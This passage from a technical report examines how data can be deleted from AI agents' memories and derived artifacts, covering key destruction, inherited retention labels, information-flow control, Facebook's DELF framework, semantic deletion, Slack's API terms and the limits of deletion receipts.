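### What destroying keys can't reach

Linera is described in a preprint, and the largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial assistants. A better model might copy more or fewer secrets into its memories, which would change how much the simpler schemes leak, but Linera's guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Ameur and colleagues have published their code and a log of every model call, so other researchers can check the figures.

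The lineage graph is not encrypted, because the system needs the parents' tags to compute keys. Someone who steals the files after a deletion can still see the deleted item's size, when the system stored it and how many artifacts came from it. If an employee filed a complaint on a known date, a burst of deleted items from that day could reveal something about the complaint even though the text is unreadable.

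A larger gap is information that the user repeated or implied in other messages. *MemCut* first tested deleting only the message that stated each secret and everything derived from that message. A model given the remaining evidence still identified 85 to 99 per cent of the secrets in multiple-choice questions. Linera would leave the same evidence readable. Deleting an average of three messages per secret would have been enough to hide it, but someone would have to identify the right ones.

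Linera also can't erase text that has already left the memory store, such as a summary that a colleague saved or forwarded, or remove text from the weights of a model trained on it. In their tests, Ameur and colleagues ran open models themselves, partly on an academic computing centre's hardware. An employer that uses a hosted model sends the provider the readable text of every message and memory in the context, and the provider keeps its logs for its own retention periods, whatever happens to S.

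## Retention labels that derived artifacts would inherit

Linera can make everything derived from a source unreadable, but someone has to specify when. A retention schedule does this with a date, and so far only the source has one. The agent's software could work out a date for each artifact as the agent writes it, because the software tracks which items are in the model's context.

### What the label would contain

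The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing standard. Its label has five fields:

- a keep-until date, K, before which nobody may delete the item;
- a delete-by date, D;
- a list of the legal holds that cover the item;
- the people it concerns, as random identifiers, so that an erasure request finds "the warehouse complaint" without a name;
- its parents, meaning the items in the model's context.

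An artifact that inherits every parent's duties takes the latest K and the earliest D:

K = max(K₁, …, Kₙ) and D = min(D₁, …, Dₙ)

The employer can obey both only if K is no later than D. The artifact also takes on all its parents' holds and people.

Suppose the complaint in the grievance file was about unsafe forklifts. On 10 February 2026 the manager asks the agent for a briefing on the company that maintains the forklifts, and the agent writes it from the grievance file and the maintenance contract.

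| Field | Grievance file | Contract | Briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep until (K) | No date | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |
| Delete by (D) | 1 March 2026 | No date | 1 March 2026 |
| Holds | None | None | None |
| People | The employee | The contractor's director | Both |
| Parents | None | None | The file and the contract |

The employer can't comply with the briefing's label. If the software gave retention priority over deletion, as Purview does for conflicts on a single item, the employer would keep an account of the grievance for almost four years and ten months after its own schedule required deletion.

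Such conflicts would be routine because many labels keep an item for a period and delete it at the end, so K and D are the same day. A joint summary of two grievance files due for deletion on 1 and 8 March 2026 would inherit a K of 8 March and a D of 1 March. Allowing 90 days between K and D would prevent a conflict only if the files' dates were within 90 days of each other.

Usually the briefing doesn't need K. The employer meets its duty to keep the contract by keeping the contract itself, and it has no duty to keep a paraphrase. A derived artifact should therefore normally inherit D but not K, which always leaves a date the software can follow. The exception is a document the employer has acted on. If the manager ended the maintenance contract because of the briefing, the briefing is a record of that decision and needs its own retention period in the schedule. Someone then has to decide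 how much of the grievance that record should contain.

### Deleting, rewriting or splitting the briefing

The simplest course is to delete the briefing on 1 March. The contract remains, so the agent can write a new briefing from it if anyone asks.

If staff are still using the briefing, the agent can rewrite it from the contract alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing unauthorised cached copies before this kind of re-derivation. The old briefing must stay out of the model's context during the rewrite, and so must the manager's original request if it mentioned the complaint. The new version has no deletion date, but it no longer covers whether the contractor's work led to a complaint, which may have been the reason for writing it. Any corrections the manager typed into the old version are also lost, unless the software saved them as a separate source.

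The agent could instead have written the briefing in three parts on 10 February: one from the grievance file, one from the contract and one comparing them. On 1 March the software would delete the first and third parts and keep the second. This works only if the grievance was not in the context when the agent wrote the contract part. Otherwise the grievance might lead the agent to dwell on a clause about forklift brakes. Splitting takes three calls to the model instead of one, so it is worth doing mainly for documents that staff will use for years, and deleting the whole briefing is enough in ordinary cases.

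### When a legal hold arrives later

Suppose the employee sues and the employer puts a hold on the grievance file on 20 February. The agent wrote the briefing ten days earlier, when there was no hold. If the briefing only copied its parents' labels that day, the deletion job will delete it on 1 March, although it could be evidence of what the manager knew. The software therefore has to check the parents' current labels before each deletion, or update every descendant when a hold begins.

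The hold should suspend D without erasing it. If the lawyers release the hold on 15 June 2027, the file and the briefing will be long overdue for deletion, and the software should delete them at once. If a second hold also covers the briefing, the software must keep it until the lawyers release that hold too, so the label needs a list of holds rather than a yes-or-no flag. Until all holds are released, the agent shouldn't use the briefing in ordinary work, because the employer is keeping it only for the lawsuit. Rewriting the briefing from the contract would destroy evidence unless the employer had saved a protected copy of the old version.

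If a file's retention period starts when an employee leaves, a summary of the file has no deletion date to inherit until she does. The software also has to keep a file's label after deleting the file. If it deletes the grievance file and its label together, any summary it overlooked loses its only link to the deletion date.

### Labels that already follow data through agents

Security researchers have built much of what inherited retention labels would need, but for a different purpose. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and combines them as software processes the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic rule that anything derived from both a public source and a secret source is secret.

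*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this to agents. A label can list who may read an item. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES tracks the labels through model and tool calls and checks them before consequential actions, such as sending an email. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in a public set of tests that use hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent.

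FIDES tracks secrecy and trustworthiness, not dates, but D would fit the same design. The software would take the earliest date among the sources, just as it allows only the readers whom every source allows. Adding K is harder because retention labels, such as those in Microsoft 365, have no strictest choice that an agent can always obey. Reader lists do, since the agent can show the text to nobody if necessary.

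Retention labels would also have to last from one task to the next. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that carries security labels across a persistent agent's tasks. Each step also inherits the label of whatever led the agent to take it. Under that rule, if the agent set a reminder to inspect the forklifts only because it had read the grievance, the reminder would expire with the grievance, even if its wording came from another source.

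The main difficulty is tracking labels through the language model, which is still an open problem according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Software therefore has to follow the sound rule, as Linera does, and every item eventually has every label. If the labels are expiry dates, a memory written with 20 items in context would expire when the first of them did, so an agent could lose most of its memory early, much as the survival formula predicts for Linera.

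FIDES limits this by storing some tool results where the main model can't see them. When the agent needs a detail, a second model with no access to tools reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. This way, an agent could check whether a grievance file is closed without putting the complaint in its main context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests instead that labels estimate how much each source contributed. Like Linera's attributed rule, this could miss a small but sensitive detail, such as the employee's name.

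*A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (2011) uses the example of a ticket machine that charges a card, erases the number and keeps its last four digits in a log. Anyone who reads the program can see which digits it keeps. An employer might similarly want to keep the fact that a complaint occurred and erase the details. But if a language model writes the summary, the employer can't tell from the model's code which details it will contain.

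### How Facebook made developers plan for deletion

Facebook, now Meta, had to work out how to delete linked data before it had agents. When a user deletes a group, for example, its posts, photos and comments should go too. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes the framework the company built for this. Developers have to mark each type of link between stored items as *deep*, *shallow* or reference-counted. Deleting an item also deletes whatever its deep links lead to, but not what its shallow links lead to. The link from a user to her photos is deep and the link back is shallow, so deleting her account removes the photos, but deleting a photo leaves the account.

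Developers rarely planned for deletion unless the software required it. Between April and July 2019, when DELF did not yet require them to specify deletion behaviour for some Instagram data, they introduced 70 types of link and provided for deletion in only 14. Where DELF did require a choice, an expert review found that developers chose correctly 97.6 per cent of the time.

A wrong label could lead to too little deletion or too much. Developers had marked 23 types of link to life events, such as weddings, as shallow, which would have left the details in storage after a user deleted the account. DELF's checks found this before it caused any harm. In October 2019, Instagram's developers reused a deep link in a new feature for sharing photos, so anyone who shared a photo in a discussion thread and then deleted the thread also deleted the original photo. Users removed about 17,000 photos this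 way, and engineers restored them from a temporary log. Keeping data long enough to undo such mistakes delays its final deletion. Facebook allowed 90 days for a deletion and up to 90 more for back-ups.

An employer could adopt DELF's central rule by blocking an agent from saving any type of item until the agent's developers have specified how items of that type will be deleted. The link from a file to its summary would be marked "deep", meaning that deleting the file also deletes the summary. However, DELF follows only links that the software already stores, so it would miss the summary unless the agent's software had recorded the link. DELF also excludes data warehouses and other stores where finding and deleting a single record is impractical, which would include many agent logs.

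Among later systems, K9db (2023) builds deletion of a user's data into a database for web applications, and Edna (2023) lets applications hide a user's data and reveal it again. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues argue in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) that deleting everything that belongs to a user can remove a lot of data without making clear what someone could still infer from the rest.

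### What the remaining data still reveal

Chakraborty and colleagues want deletion to limit what people can infer afterwards, as well as remove a value from query results and storage. They call this *semantic* deletion. Ding and colleagues cite this work in their survey and consider semantic guarantees a better goal for agents' memories than removing records.

In the paper's example, a company deletes one software engineer's salary band from a table of employees. Two colleagues with the same team, title, level and manager are both in band B4, so anyone can guess the missing value. The company could also delete the engineer's team and title, but that may create a new clue. If those details predict pay only from band B3 upwards, deleting them suggests that the hidden band is B3 or higher.

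A semantic guarantee limits how far the system can change an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability π, sees the remaining data V and the pattern of deletions P, and ends with a probability π′. In the grievance case, a new manager might put the chance that a particular employee has filed a complaint at 5 per cent. If the agent's other memories mention a mediation meeting and a sudden change of shifts, she might raise it to 60 per cent, even though the file and everything derived from it are gone. The guarantee can allow some change in belief. One reasonable target is to allow only what people could have inferred if the company had never stored the deleted value. P2E2, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, aims for this target but doesn't control what the pattern of deletions reveals.

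Such a guarantee covers only the inferences that someone has written down as rules. Chakraborty and colleagues express this as:

total leakage ≤ leakage through the listed rules + slack

The slack covers every inference the rules miss. A salary table needs only a few rules, but an agent's free-text memories allow so many inferences that the slack would probably be most of the total. The guarantee can also lapse, for example when new records make an old pattern easier to see. The paper is a short research agenda with no experiments, so an employer can't yet use it to certify a deletion.

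### Fetching the source each time

An agent that fetches a source each time it needs it and stores no copy has fewer artifacts to label. In 2025 Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, required outside apps to work this way. Its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) applied to new apps from 29 May and to existing ones from 30 June. According to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the terms prohibit bulk exports, persistent copies, archives, indexes and long-term data stores.

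Apps can instead search Slack for each question and receive only messages and files that the user may see. Slack tells developers in *Using the Real-time Search API*, "You must not store or copy any of the data retrieved from this API." Unlike the connectors described earlier, these apps have no index of their own in which a deleted message could survive, and they stop showing a private channel's messages to a manager who leaves it.

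The app's answers then depend on Slack's search. Searching by meaning is slower than searching by keyword and requires a plan that includes Slack's AI search. Keyword search leaves out presentations and images and doesn't recognise synonyms, so a search for "revenue" misses a message about "profit". Slack also limits how often apps can search. Glean, which sells a tool for searching across all of a company's software, complained to its customers that query-by-query access would limit their results to "the scope and quality of Slack's search technology". An app that can't build an index also can't easily look for trends across years of messages.

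Salesforce says the change protects customers' data, but the National Law Review reports that many in the industry suspect it wants to keep the conversations for its own AI products. Both could be true, and the effect on deletion is the same either way. The article also warns that customers who built their own language models on Slack archives would have to redesign them. Slack (2025) contradicted this in October, saying that the section on distributed apps had never applied to customers' internal apps. It also added wording on temporary caching and storage required by law, so even outside apps may sometimes hold a copy.

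An agent that fetches files instead of indexing them can still store what it reads. If the agent in the original grievance example had fetched the file without indexing anything, there would have been no embedding, but the summary, the memory entry and the log line would still have existed on 1 March, and each would have needed a deletion date.

### What a deletion receipt can prove

An employer may also have to show an employee or a regulator that it carried out a deletion. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a certificate with two clauses, one giving the time of physical removal and one limiting what people can still infer. Current deletion receipts mostly cover removal.

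*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes an agent memory program that searches each of its stores again after a deletion. It reports full success only if every search confirms that the data is gone, then seals the deletion receipt with a code that exposes later changes. This is a good check against honest mistakes, and it could have caught the old text in mem0's history table if the developers had listed that table as a store. The receipt doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. For copies held by outside recipients, the employer can add only that it sent the notice the GDPR requires.

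*VCT* (2026) lets users do some of the checking. The provider keeps a tree of hashes for each account. When a user deletes a conversation, the provider replaces that conversation's entry with a deletion record, and the user's software recalculates the top hash to confirm the change. Like the signed record of key changes in *Ghost Vectors*, this proves only that the provider updated its own records.

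A valid seal likewise doesn't establish that a receipt is true or that the code behind it worked correctly (*MMLA*, 2026). The paper also proves that a system of fixed size can't keep a record of an unlimited number of deletions. With B bits it has only 2^B possible states, so two different deletion histories must eventually produce the same state. An employer that keeps a register of deletions therefore has to let it grow, store it elsewhere or give it a retention period of its own.

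A set of valid receipts can also be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a public log of agents' actions in which anyone can detect a changed entry, but whoever runs the log can withhold some receipts. A copy that the operator never registered would have no receipt at all.

A dishonest operator can defeat all of these methods by copying the data first. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary data leaves no trace, so a server can't prove that it kept no secret back-up. Ding and colleagues report the same weakness in machine unlearning, where a provider can secretly retain the data and still pass a verification test. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions limited proofs for devices whose memory has a known maximum size. A tester could, for instance, fill such a device with random data, which leaves no room for the old data, and then ask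 for all the random data back. A cloud provider could pass this test and still keep the old data by adding another disk.

Quantum computers could in theory offer stronger proof of deletion, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A server could store encrypted data in quantum states and later prove that it had deleted the data. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) works towards letting people with ordinary computers use such servers. This would do little for an agent's memory, because the model has to read ordinary text, and whoever runs the model can copy that text.

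Receipts are still useful when an operator might lie, because they replace a general promise with a dated statement about named stores. If a canary planted before the deletion appears in an answer afterwards, that is evidence that the statement was wrong. For the grievance file, a useful receipt would list the personnel system, the shared folder, the memory store, the vector database and the logs, and describe the search that found nothing in each. It would also give the date the last back-up expires and record that a colleague had forwarded the summary by email.
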